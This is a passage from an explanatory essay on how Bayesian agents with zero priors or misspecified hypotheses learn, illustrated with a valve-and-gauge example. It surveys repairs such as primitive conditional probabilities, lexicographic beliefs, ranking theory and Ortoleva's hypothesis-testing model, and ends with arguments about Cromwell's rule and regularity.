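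An agent can also predict the next observation well without meeting the theorem's condition. In another of QuantEcon's examples, two agents spread their credence over all the possible biases of a coin. One initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89, while the true probability is 0.65. Like the person with the coin in the first section, neither gives positive credence to the exact bias, so each gives zero credence to the share of heads approaching exactly 0.65. Their predictions for the next toss nevertheless converge to 0.65. *Compatible Measures and Merging* identifies a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient for a limited kind of merging, in which predictions need to become accurate only for events in the near future and may still be inaccurate at exceptional times.

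Merging can also take a long time. QuantEcon measures the distance between two agents' predictions about the whole future on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations that used the same two priors and varied the coin's bias from run to run, the average distance was still about 0.3 after 2,000 tosses.

### What if no permitted explanation fits?

The zero-prior agent recovers because a saboteur can imitate an open valve perfectly. Suppose instead that an open valve makes a gauge show "open" only nine times in ten, and that the ordinary agent knows this. The zero-prior agent still considers only independent faults, each with probability 0.01, and a saboteur who makes every gauge show "open".

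If the valve was open, the zero-prior agent may at first see several readings of "open" and become confident that there was tampering. If one gauge then shows "closed", that rules out the only kind of saboteur the agent had considered, and it returns to believing in independent faults. It now expects each further gauge to show "open" with probability 0.01, although nine in ten of them do, and no number of readings can change this. Its excess loss averages 3.8 nats per reading, so three typical readings add more loss than the 9.2 nats that was previously its maximum. It would recover only if it gave some positive weight to another explanation, such as a saboteur who lets one gauge in ten show "closed".

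Armstrong similarly expects the Kennedy agent to reach its scrambling point only if the world is complex and random enough. He says the agent will keep behaving strangely if it cannot find a way for a world without an assassination to look exactly like a world with one.

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it leaves out the process that produces the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior ends up confined, under certain conditions, to the hypotheses permitted by the prior that have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution. This divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the true distribution. The agent thus comes to believe whichever permitted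 hypothesis predicts the data best. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to models that no finite list of parameters can describe.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys this theory and shows that credence in the worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially fast. Its example is a fair coin and an agent that considers only four probabilities of heads possible, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their average excess losses per toss are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 nats respectively, so the agent settles on 0.6. If it started with equal credences and saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, it would have over 600,000 times as much credence in 0.6 as in 0.3. It becomes practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, which is false, and its total excess loss keeps growing without limit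 by about 0.02 nats per toss.

If two permitted hypotheses fit equally well, the agent may never settle on one. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo credit to Berk, the coin is again fair, but the agent permits only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds of 0.75 against 0.25, and each tail cuts them to a third. If the agent started with equal credences and heads are five ahead, it favours 0.75 by 243 to 1. As the tosses continue, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

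An agent that updated differently could do better here. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* analyses a rule other than conditionalization under which an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some mixture of its hypotheses matches them. An even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 gives heads the correct probability of 0.5. However, such an agent does not always learn better than a Bayesian.

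If an agent's hypotheses leave out the truth about one thing, it can also fail to learn the truth about another. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of an agent that sees a sequence of zeros and ones. The agent has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered places but no correct hypothesis about the odd-numbered ones. It may then fail to learn the truth about the even-numbered places as well.

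For instance, suppose that ones appear 70% of the time in even places and 50% of the time in odd places. The agent considers only two accounts possible. The first puts the frequency of ones at 70% in even places and 90% in odd places, and the second puts it at 50% and 60%. The first is exactly right about the even places, but its error about the odd ones loses it 0.51 nats per pair of places, against 0.10 for the second. The agent therefore settles on the second account and ends up wrong about both kinds of place. This can happen only because each account ties the two kinds together. If the agent's credences about them were independent, bad predictions in the odd places would not affect what it learned about the even ones.

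### Being certain of one's own ability

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who is certain that their ability is higher than it is. This amounts to a zero prior on the truth about themselves. When results disappoint, they can't lower their estimate of their own ability, so they revise their opinion of something else. A team member might decide that their teammates are lazier or less talented than they had seemed, and take more control of the work. This makes the team perform worse, which the team member takes as further evidence against the others.

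In one version of the model, the average result is

a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the person's ability, φ is an outside factor they have to learn about, and e is their action. The best action is e = φ, and L is the loss from missing it. One of the paper's applications is a friendship: a is how charming the person is, φ is how nice the friend is, e is how much deference the person shows, and the result is how well the friend treats them.

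Suppose that the person's charm is 10 but they are certain that it is 12. The friend's niceness is also 10, and each point of difference between the person's deference and the friend's niceness lowers the result by half a point. (The paper's theorems require a smooth loss function, but this simple one shows how the process works.) The person starts with the correct belief about the friend and keeps to each level of deference long enough to learn its average result.

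| Stage | Friend's niceness, as the person sees it (and deference shown) | Result expected | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| First revision | 8.67 | 20.67 | 19.33 |
| Second revision | 7.78 | 19.78 | 18.89 |
| Third revision | 7.19 | 19.19 | 18.59 |
| In the long run | 6 | 18 | 18 |

At first, the person expects 22 and gets 20. Given a charm of 12, the person can explain a result of 20 only if the friend's niceness is 8.67, so the person shows less deference. The friend then treats them worse than they expected even from a less nice friend. The process ends when the person thinks the friend's niceness is 6, expects 18 and gets 18.

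The person's predictions have recovered, like those of the zero-prior agent with the gauges, but the person now treats the friend badly. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in the long run, the person's beliefs even pass a statistical test that compares the random variation they infer with the actual variation. The person is still wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. They think returning to a deference of 10 would lower the result to 16, but it would raise it to 20.

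If the person could not change their behaviour, they would settle on 8.67 as their estimate of the friend's niceness and correctly expect a result of 20. Being able to act on what they learn makes both their belief and their results worse. Both are also worse when choosing the wrong action does more harm. If each point of misjudged deference lowered the result by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person's estimate of the friend's niceness would fall to 0 and the result to 12, so overestimating their charm by 2 points would lower their result by 8.

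Someone who underestimates themselves loses less than someone who overestimates themselves. A person who is certain that their charm is 8 ends up estimating the friend's niceness at 11.33 and loses only 0.67 points. Acting on this overly good opinion of the friend makes the results slightly worse, which corrects the opinion.

A false certainty does no harm in the long run if another false belief can cancel it completely. Heidhues and colleagues show that this happens when ability and the outside factor affect results only through a combined quantity. If a team's success depends on the members' total ability and on effort, someone who overrates themselves by 2 points and underrates the others by a total of 2 has the right total and chooses the right effort. Similarly, belief in a saboteur can explain exactly the gauge readings that an open valve would produce.

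*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory study that supports this theory. The study found that letting biased people experiment and gather new information was in some cases counterproductive.

### When the agent's choices affect the evidence

In the valve example, the agent's actions can't affect the gauge readings, but someone who sets a price learns only how customers respond to that price. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study this second kind of agent when it considers two models, both wrong. Their agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a model at random, with probabilities equal to its current credences, and acts as if that model were true.

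Suppose a firm has two models of its average revenue. In Model A, a high price brings in 10 and a low price 6; in Model B, they bring in 5 and 9. The table gives three ways the true revenues might differ from both models. If the random variation in revenue is the same normal noise in every case, each sale counts in favour of the model whose figure is closer to the true average at the price charged.

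| True revenue at high price | True revenue at low price | What happens to the firm's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Model A is closer at both prices, so the firm settles on it. |
| 9 | 10 | Each model is closer at the price it recommends, so the firm settles on one of them, partly by chance. |
| 6 | 7 | Each model is further off at the price it recommends, so the firm never settles. |

In the first case, Model A leads the firm to the better price even though its figures are wrong. In the second, the firm may settle on the high price and earn 9 forever instead of 10. In the third, charging the high price makes Model B look better and charging the low price makes Model A look better, so the firm switches back and forth although its customers haven't changed. Dai and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, these are the only possible patterns when two such models recommend different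 actions. If the firm keeps switching or settles on the worse action, its total losses grow in proportion to time.

With more than two models, the dynamics are more complicated, but the agent's long-run behaviour is still constrained. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, prove that any action an agent keeps returning to must be optimal under beliefs based on the best-fitting of its permitted models, even if its behaviour never settles down. In the third case above, both prices meet this condition. The high price is optimal under a model that fits well after a run of low prices, and the low price is optimal under a model that fits well after a run of high ones.

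## What can the agent do when it has ruled out every explanation?

In every case so far, the zero-prior agent gave the evidence positive credence because it thought a gauge might stick or somebody might tamper with it. Suppose now that the agent is certain its gauges are infallible, rules out tampering and test signals, and is sure it cannot misread a dial. It is then certain that the gauge will show "closed", but the gauge shows "open".

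The agent's credence in this reading, P(E), was 0, and so was P(W and E). The ratio that should give its new credence in W is therefore 0/0. This does not mean that the new credence is zero. If we write the rule as P(W and E) = P(W|E) × P(E), it becomes 0 = P(W|E) × 0, which is true whatever number we put in for P(W|E). The proof that zero stays zero does not cover this case. (The ordinary agent, if its gauges were infallible, would simply go from 0.1 to certainty that the valve was open. So would the indifferent agent, which would then have no outcome left to care about.)

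An agent that did not start out dogmatic can also rule out every explanation. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, points out that conditionalizing on E raises the credence in E to 1, so the credence in its negation drops to 0. If the agent became certain yesterday that a mechanic had welded the valve shut, but the mechanic had in fact welded a different one, today's reading could leave the agent with no explanation it hasn't already ruled out.

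Mathematicians sometimes define P(A|E) by convention when P(E) is 0. *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change* (Makinson, 2011) describes a rule that sets it to 1 for every claim A. This rule is convenient in some proofs, but it would make our agent certain both that the valve was open and that it was closed.

A better method, which Makinson credits to Rényi, replaces the zero-probability condition with a series of conditions that have positive probability and close in on it. His example, taken from Borel, is the probability that a random point on the earth's surface lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies exactly on the equator. The equator has no area, so the condition has probability zero, but we can use narrower and narrower bands around it instead. The answer is always 1/2 if each band has the same width all the way round, and higher if every band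 is wider in the west.

The valve has the same problem. Let w be a tiny prior on W and f a tiny probability that the gauge is stuck, so that the credence in W after an "open" reading is w / (w + (1 − w) × f). As both shrink towards zero, this credence approaches 0.99 if w is always 100 times as large as f, and 0.01 if f is always 100 times as large as w. The agent needs to know which of the two possibilities it has ruled out is less far-fetched, and it can't work that out from two probabilities of zero.

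### Jeffrey's rule does not help

Perhaps the trouble is that the agent treats the reading as certain, which Jeffrey's rule does not require. If a look at the gauge gives the agent credence x that it shows "open", then its new credence in W is

P(W|"open") × x + P(W|"closed") × (1 − x).

Suppose the agents read the gauge that sticks with probability 0.01 in bad light, and are 70% sure that it shows "open". The ordinary agent's new credence in W is 0.917 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.64. The zero-prior agent's is 0 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0. It would still be zero with more possible readings, as long as each had positive credence, because the agent's credence in W given each reading would be zero, and a weighted average of zeros is zero. If the gauge is infallible, P(W|"open") is undefined for the zero-prior agent, so the formula has no value.

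We could let the experience raise the credence in W directly, but then we would be giving the rule the new belief as an input instead of having the agent use the rule to work it out. Carnap raised this difficulty in his letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule and dropped it because he could not say where such inputs should come from. According to Schwarz, nobody has found a plausible answer since.

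### Could the agent backtrack?

A reader commenting on Armstrong's post about the Kennedy agent, *JFK was not assassinated*, asked whether the agent would ever question its own sanity. Armstrong thought that it might behave as if it did, but that the real issue was that the agent can change its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, which has no effect on a prior of zero.

The reader then asked where the agent gets its priors and whether it could acquire new ones. Armstrong replied that it might, but that this would be a different design, though not necessarily a bad one, and not what people normally mean by priors. The reader accepted that an agent that has completely ruled something out will discard it forever, unless it can go back over its reasoning and undo the mistake, as people do. The reader added that this ability would be very useful to a fallible agent, especially one that can't be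 sure its list of hypotheses is complete.

Both have a point. Armstrong is right about an agent that consists of a single prior and the rule of conditionalization. But nothing prevents us from building one that can backtrack, provided that it keeps some information besides its current credences. The repairs below differ in what the agent keeps. (Armstrong also mentions a cruder remedy. One of his designs is an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which believes that nobody will ever read its answer. Once somebody has read it, he would simply reset the Oracle.)

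### Conditional probabilities as the starting point

Hájek thinks the ratio formula is a constraint on conditional probability, not a definition of it, and that it applies when the condition has a definite, positive probability. He proves that if there are uncountably many possibilities, every assignment of probabilities gives uncountably many genuine possibilities zero, an infinitesimal, a vague range of values or no value at all. Yet we often have a definite conditional probability in such cases, as with the equator. He therefore takes conditional probability as basic and explains unconditional probability in terms of it.

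An agent of this kind has a credence in each claim A given each condition B, including many conditions that it is certain are false. Makinson sets out axioms for such credences, which I simplify to three rules for conditions that are logically possible:

1. Logically equivalent conditions give the same credences.
2. Given any fixed condition B, the credences behave like ordinary probabilities, and the credence in B itself is 1.
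3. P(A and C|B) = P(A|B) × P(C|A and B).

Popper's system requires the second rule only for conditions with positive probability. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's 1940 system requires it for every consistent condition.

Suppose our agent is certain that the valve was closed and the gauge works. Conditional on an "open" reading, its credence is 0.6 that the valve was open and the gauge works, and 0.4 that the valve was closed and the gauge is stuck. When the gauge shows "open", the agent's credence in W rises from 0 to 0.6. If a mechanic then proves that the gauge works, the third rule raises that credence to 1.

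The figures 0.6 and 0.4 do not come from anything else the agent believes. The axioms equally allow 0 and 1, in which case the agent would blame the gauge as before.

A more serious weakness is that the repair works only if the agent gave the evidence a credence of exactly zero. If the agent allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the gauge sticks, the third rule gives 0 = 0.000000001 × P(W|"open"). P(W|"open") must then be 0, and the agent becomes certain that the gauge is faulty. The agent can therefore learn that the valve was open only if it considers its gauge perfect.

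Such an agent may also be limited in what it can express. A dart thrown at random has probability zero of hitting the exact center of a target, but that still seems more likely than 0 being equal to 1. *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2025) argues that we cannot derive comparisons of likelihood from conditional probabilities that are taken as basic.

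### A list of fallback beliefs

The economists Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel proposed in 1991 that an agent could have an ordered list of probability functions. The agent compares acts by their expected utility under the first function and consults the next one only to break a tie. These probabilities are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then, if that is the same, by the second. When evidence arrives, the agent removes every function that gave the evidence probability zero and conditionalizes the rest on it.

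In the valve example, the top function could give probability 1 to a closed valve with a working gauge. The fallback could give 0.6 to an open valve with a working gauge and 0.4 to a closed valve with a stuck gauge. The top function gives an "open" reading probability 0, so after that reading the agent uses the fallback, and its credence in W becomes 0.6.

So far this matches the agent with basic conditional probabilities, but here W can affect choices even before the reading. If this agent is offered a free ticket that pays $100 if the valve was open, the ticket is worth $0 under the top function, the same as declining it. The ticket is worth $60 under the fallback, which breaks the tie, so the agent takes it. But even if the prize were a billion dollars, the agent would not pay a cent for the ticket, and would refuse it if it came with a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a cent.

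This violates a continuity condition of standard expected utility theory, also called the Archimedean condition. Under this condition, an agent that prefers a ticket to nothing should still prefer it after a small enough risk of a slightly bad outcome is added. The list also doesn't help an agent that has even a slight doubt about its gauge. If the top function gives a stuck gauge a one-in-a-billion chance, the "open" reading doesn't rule out that function, and W still matters only for breaking ties.

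### Ranking the possibilities

The AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, doesn't use probabilities. An agent either believes a sentence or does not. If new information is compatible with its beliefs, the agent adds it and draws the consequences, which is called expansion. If the agent did the same with information that contradicts its beliefs, it could derive any sentence, including that the valve was both open and closed. So it must give up some old beliefs before adding the new information, which is called revision. Makinson compares conditionalization to expansion, because an agent that conditionalizes never gives up a certainty.

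Delgrande's *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* lists the AGM postulates. Among other things, the agent must believe the new information, remain consistent unless the information contradicts itself, and keep all its beliefs if there is no conflict. When there is a conflict, the postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up. Our agent believes that the valve was closed and that the gauge works, but the reading "open" is incompatible with holding both beliefs, so the agent faces the Duhem problem again.

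Katsuno and Mendelzon showed in 1991 that an agent satisfies the postulates if and only if it ranks all possible worlds by plausibility and, on learning something, believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds consistent with what it learned. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory uses numbers as the ranks. The most plausible worlds have rank 0, and the agent disbelieves worlds with higher ranks more firmly. After each observation, the agent removes the worlds that conflict with it and lowers the remaining ranks equally until the lowest is 0. Here is one ranking for the valve.

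| Valve at noon | Gauge | Rank before | Rank after an "open" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | working | 0 | removed |
| open | working | 2 | 0 |
| closed | stuck | 3 | 1 |
| open | stuck | 5 | 3 |

The agent now believes that the valve was open and that the gauge works. If we swapped ranks 2 and 3, it would believe that the gauge was stuck.

Ranks also allow evidence to build up. Suppose that an open valve has rank 10 and that each stuck gauge adds 3. After three "open" readings, the world with a closed valve and three stuck gauges has rank 9, so the agent still blames the gauges. After a fourth, a closed valve would require four stuck gauges, which has rank 12, so the agent accepts that the valve was open. The agent disbelieved W firmly but only to a finite degree, so its attitude was more like a very small probability than like zero. The theory does allow worlds with no rank, and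 these remain impossible whatever the agent observes.

Not every theory of this kind would have the agent change its mind about the past. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) recounts an example in which somebody believes that a beaker contains acid, dips litmus paper into it and sees the paper turn blue, which indicates a base. The sensible response is to admit that the beaker never held acid. But one prominent theory, made for worlds that change, treats each observation as the result of some event, so the person has to conclude that the test failed or that somebody switched the contents. An agent that followed this theory would explain away contrary evidence much as the zero-prior agent does, even if none of its priors were zero.

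The main drawback of AGM and ranking theory is that they are coarse. An agent that just believes the valve was open has no probability to use in an expected utility calculation, so it cannot tell whether a $60 repair is worth the money. The requirement to believe new information is also too strict for noisy sources. Delgrande examines an agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem on unreliable observations and believes whatever is true in every world of a sufficiently probable set. This agent violates most of the AGM postulates. It may not believe a report the first time, but it will after enough repetitions.

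David Lewis's method of imaging keeps probabilities but still orders worlds by closeness. When the agent learns E, it moves the probability of each world where E is false to the nearest world where E is true, or divides it among the nearest worlds if several are tied. Our agent gives all its probability to a closed valve and a working gauge. If we measure distance by the number of facts that differ, an open valve with a working gauge and a closed valve with a stuck gauge are equally near, so each gets 0.5.

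However, an imaging agent departs from conditionalization even in everyday cases. Bob, for example, learned that a die had landed on an even number. If he moves the probability of each odd number to its nearest even neighbours, he ends up with 5/12 for two, 1/3 for four and 1/4 for six, whereas conditionalization would give 1/3 to each.

### Choosing a new prior

Of these repairs, the ones built on basic conditional probabilities or fallback lists do nothing unless the evidence had a credence of exactly zero. The economist Pietro Ortoleva wanted an agent that also reacts to evidence it thought merely very improbable, and whose preferences at any one time are entirely standard, which lexicographic preferences are not. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, calls the result the Hypothesis Testing model, and a 2010 working paper of the same title gives the details. It works as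 follows:

1. The agent has several conceivable priors, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it seems. It uses only the one with the greatest weight.
2. When information arrives, the agent checks how probable the prior in use made all the information so far. If the figure is above a fixed threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual.
3. If the figure is at or below the threshold, the agent rejects the prior. It multiplies the weight of each conceivable prior by the probability which that prior gave to the information, picks the prior with the highest score, and conditionalizes that one instead.

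Suppose the agent has two priors. The closed prior has weight 0.95 and gives W probability 0. The open-minded prior has weight 0.05 and gives W probability 0.5. The threshold is 0.001. Both priors give stuck gauges and tampering the same probabilities as in the example with several gauges, so no reading is impossible. For comparison, the last column shows a standard Bayesian who averages the two priors from the start and so begins with a credence of 0.025 in W.

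| "Open" readings | Probability under the closed prior | Score of the closed prior | Score of the open-minded prior | Ortoleva's agent: credence in W | Averaging Bayesian: credence in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0096 | 0.0253 | 0 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0250 | 0.9998 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0250 | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

After one reading, the open-minded prior already has the higher score, but the reading was not surprising enough to make the agent compare scores, so it continues to blame the gauge. The second reading brings the probability below the threshold, and the agent's credence in W jumps from 0 to 0.9998. A third reading changes almost nothing, though it would leave the closed prior with a score of about 0.0001, against 0.025 for the open-minded prior. The agent learns too little at first and then slightly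 too much, compared with the averaging Bayesian.

Ortoleva intends this. He cites evidence that people overreact to unexpected and dramatic news, and imagines an investor who questions her whole economic model after a financial crisis to which it had assigned a very low probability. He accepts that using only one prior may look irrational. But working with many models at once may take a lot of effort, and simple theories sometimes predict better because they do not fit accidental patterns in the data.

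With infallible gauges, a threshold of zero is enough. The agent then conditionalizes whenever it can and picks a new prior only when P(E) is 0. If the open-minded prior also treats the gauges as infallible, a single "open" reading raises the credence in W from 0 to 1. This comes close to what Armstrong's reader had in mind, since the agent goes back to an earlier stage of its reasoning and starts again. But it can go back only as far as its list of conceivable priors. If they all give W a probability of 0, picking a new one will not change that.

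A positive threshold has the awkward side effect that evidence unrelated to the valve can make the agent reject its prior. Suppose the agent sees one "open" reading and also watches ten tosses of a fair coin. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1,024, which is already below 0.001, so the sequence and the reading together make the agent reject its prior. The tosses do not affect which prior has the higher score, but they cause the agent to compare the scores, and it switches to the open-minded prior, which has the higher score. After that one reading, the agent's credence in W is 0.99 with the coin tosses and 0 without them.

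Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, points out that an agent may be certain to observe some event that it considers very improbable. He also objects that Ortoleva's axioms permit almost any way of revising beliefs, because someone who can choose the weights and priors afterwards can fit nearly any behaviour. This objection matters to an economist who wants to test the model, but less to a designer who fixes the weights, priors and threshold in advance, as we did for the valve.

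### Can a bookmaker exploit the change of mind?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Weinstein proves that if an agent gives every possible course of events some positive probability, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it exactly if it sometimes departs from conditionalization. The closed prior does not meet this condition, since it excludes W, but a bookmaker can exploit Ortoleva's agent all the same. Three bets are enough:

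- Before the readings, the agent gives away a ticket that pays $100 if the first two gauges both show "open" and the valve was open. It charges nothing, because it considers this impossible.
- Also before the readings, it accepts a bet that wins $98 if the first two gauges both show "open" and otherwise loses 1.9 cents. This looks slightly favourable, since it gives two such readings a probability of 0.0002.
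- If both gauges do show "open", it pays $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if the valve was open, because it is now 99.98% confident that it was.

If both gauges show "open", the agent loses $1, whether or not the valve was open. If they do not, it loses 1.9 cents.

The guaranteed part of the loss is therefore small. Weinstein shows that it can't exceed the agent's initial credence that it will ever change its prior in this way, multiplied by the most it can lose on bets made afterwards. If someone expects such a change with probability 5% and never risks more than $100 after one, their guaranteed loss is at most $5. For our agent the limit is 0.0002 × $99, or about 2 cents.

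But the limit depends on the agent's own credences, which may be badly wrong. If the bookmaker leaves out the second bet, the agent loses $99 whenever both gauges show "open" and nothing otherwise. The ordinary agent puts the chance of that loss at about one in ten, while Ortoleva's agent puts it at one in 5,000.

An agent that departs from conditionalization only when P(E) is 0 initially gives zero credence to ever departing from it, so the limit is zero and nobody can guarantee a profit from the agent. The agent with basic conditional probabilities can still do badly. It may give away a $100 ticket on W and then pay $60 for an identical one after an "open" reading, losing $60 in that case and gaining nothing in any other. The lexicographic agent would not give the ticket away, because its fallback function breaks the tie in favor of keeping it. It would sell the ticket for a cent, but then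 it is a cent better off if the gauge shows "closed".

Weinstein thinks a small exposure to Dutch books can be worth accepting. A strict Bayesian who is certain that a coin is fair must still expect heads with probability 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. If she instead allows for every possible bias, she can learn that the coin has two heads, but a long run of strictly alternating heads and tails will only persuade her that it is fair. To avoid all such mistakes, she would have to think of every pattern before the first toss. Weinstein compares her to a chess player who must choose an entire strategy before the game begins.

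## Is a very small prior better than zero, and is zero ever justified?

The agent would need none of these repairs if it had started with a small positive prior on W. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended such priors in general. His policy, which he called Cromwell's rule, is that only claims that logic alone can prove false or true should get probability 0 or 1. He named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the synod of the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Rasmusen's *Cromwell's Rule* (2009) repeats Lindley's example of someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese. Armies of astronauts could come back carrying the cheese without convincing that person. Lindley thought this "surely absurd" (quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*).

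### How much does a tiny prior buy?

A cautious agent might have a prior of one in a million on W and read the same gauges as before. If a closed valve can produce an "open" reading only through independent faults, each with probability 0.01, then each "open" reading multiplies the odds on W by 100. Three such readings bring the agent's credence in W to 50%. The result is very different if there is also a probability of 0.0001 that somebody tampered with all the gauges.

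| "Open" readings | Credence in W, independent faults only | Credence in W, tampering also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.0099 |

With tampering in the picture, the agent's credence in W never rises above about 1%, however many gauges it reads. Tampering predicts each "open" reading exactly as well as an open valve does, so no reading can change the ratio between the two, which was 100 to 1 in favour of tampering from the start. If w is the prior on W and t is the probability of tampering, the ceiling is

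w / [w + (1 − w) × t].

The gauges can therefore raise W above 50% only if the agent initially considered an open valve more probable than a closed valve combined with tampering.

The same limit applies to Lindley's astronauts. Someone who gives the cheese theory one chance in a million, but gives one in ten thousand to a hoax involving every astronaut, will still believe in the hoax after the thousandth astronaut has landed. More astronauts won't persuade this person of the cheese theory, though the positive prior means that a different kind of evidence could.

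The cautious agent needs evidence that the saboteur could not have produced. Suppose again that an open valve would have filled a tank, but that the tank is in a locked room no saboteur could enter. If the valve was closed, only an unrelated leak could have filled the tank, and this has probability 0.0001 whether or not anybody touched the gauges. After ten "open" readings, the agent opens the room and finds the tank full. The odds on W go up by a factor of 10,000, from about 1:100 to about 100:1, so the agent's credence in W rises from 0.01 to 0.99. Without the gauge readings, the full tank would have raised its credence only from one in a million to 0.01. The zero-prior agent, given the same evidence, becomes certain that there was both a leak and a problem with the gauges.

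Before anybody opens the room, the cautious agent is 99% sure of tampering and the zero-prior agent is practically 100% sure, but they may still act differently if the stakes are high. Insurance that pays $10,000 if the valve was open is worth one cent to the cautious agent at the outset and $99 after ten readings, while it is never worth anything to the zero-prior agent.

If W is false, the cautious agent is barely less accurate than an otherwise identical agent with a prior of zero. Its total log loss is at most about a millionth of a nat greater. But the size of the prior matters. An agent with a prior of one in a trillion would have a credence in W of only 1 in 10,000 after the gauges and the tank. It would need another independent piece of evidence as strong as the tank to reach 50%, and one more to be nearly certain.

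### What should count as impossible?

Philosophers defend a principle similar to Cromwell's rule, called regularity, which says that a rational agent gives credence zero only to what is impossible. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek goes through several versions, which differ in what they count as impossible. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no law of logic, but nobody needs to give it a positive credence. The world could have contained no thinking beings, but anyone who considers that possibility is thinking, and so can rule it out. Hájek finds regularity most plausible when possibility is defined by the agent's own state of mind. An agent should then give positive credence to whatever its state of mind leaves open, for instance because it is not certain that the claim is false.

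The zero-prior agent does not violate this version, because it is certain that the valve was closed. If it is irrational, the reason must be that its certainty was unjustified. Cromwell's rule requires both regularity and the further principle that a rational agent must treat everything that is possible in some wider sense, such as logically possible, as a live possibility. Easwaran (2014) separates the two in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*.

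David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave the best-known arguments for regularity in 1980. Lewis wanted agents to be able to conditionalize on anything that might turn out to be true, and the ratio formula allows this only if the evidence has positive probability. Easwaran replies that we can take conditional credences as basic instead, as in the repair described above.

Lewis and Skyrms also objected that an agent with a zero prior in a claim would stubbornly refuse to believe it whatever the evidence. Easwaran replies that if an agent can learn something to which it gave zero credence, then basic conditional credences also allow it to raise other credences from zero. If nobody can ever learn such a thing, for instance because it would take an infinitely precise measurement, then never coming to believe it isn't stubborn. The second point works for infinitely precise claims, but it doesn't excuse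 the zero-prior agent. Gauge readings and a full tank are ordinary evidence to which that agent gave positive credence. They convince the cautious agent but leave the zero-prior agent's credence in W at zero.

Skyrms also argued from betting that an agent with zero credence in a claim should consider it fair to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Unless the agent is certain that the claim is false, it has then accepted a bet that it might lose and cannot win. Easwaran thinks we should not assume that an agent finds a bet fair just because its expected value is zero. The agent can also consider the possible outcomes, see that it could lose but not win, and keep the ticket.

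Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against zero for a wider audience in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He converts probabilities to log odds, measured in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds). On this scale, the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move between them. The cautious agent starts at −60 decibels. The gauges can add at most 40 and the tank adds another 40, so the agent ends at about +20, or 99%. Probability 0 corresponds to minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can move an agent to it or away from it.

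This is a good reason to think that nobody could reach certainty by collecting evidence of finite strength. But it does not show that an agent can't start out certain, as the zero-prior agent does. Yudkowsky also says that an ordinary die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge. He concedes that, without certainty, mathematicians would have to rederive the theorems that assume the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1.

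### The dart that has to land somewhere

The main objection to regularity is that some possibilities seem too specific to have any positive probability. Suppose someone throws a dart with an infinitely thin tip at a square board, and the probability of hitting any region is proportional to its area. Consider the vertical line through the exact center. The dart has probability 1/10 of hitting a strip around that line that is a tenth as wide as the board, and 1/1,000 of hitting one that is a thousandth as wide. Every such strip contains the line, however narrow the strip is, so the probability of hitting the line must be less than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Zero is the only real-number probability that small. Yet the dart could hit this line as easily as any other vertical line on the board.

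Spreading the probability unevenly would not solve the problem. At most ten points can each have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. We could therefore put all the points with positive probability in a list, possibly an endless one. But Cantor proved that no such list contains every point on a line. Nearly all the points get probability zero however we assign the probabilities, and the dart may hit one of them.

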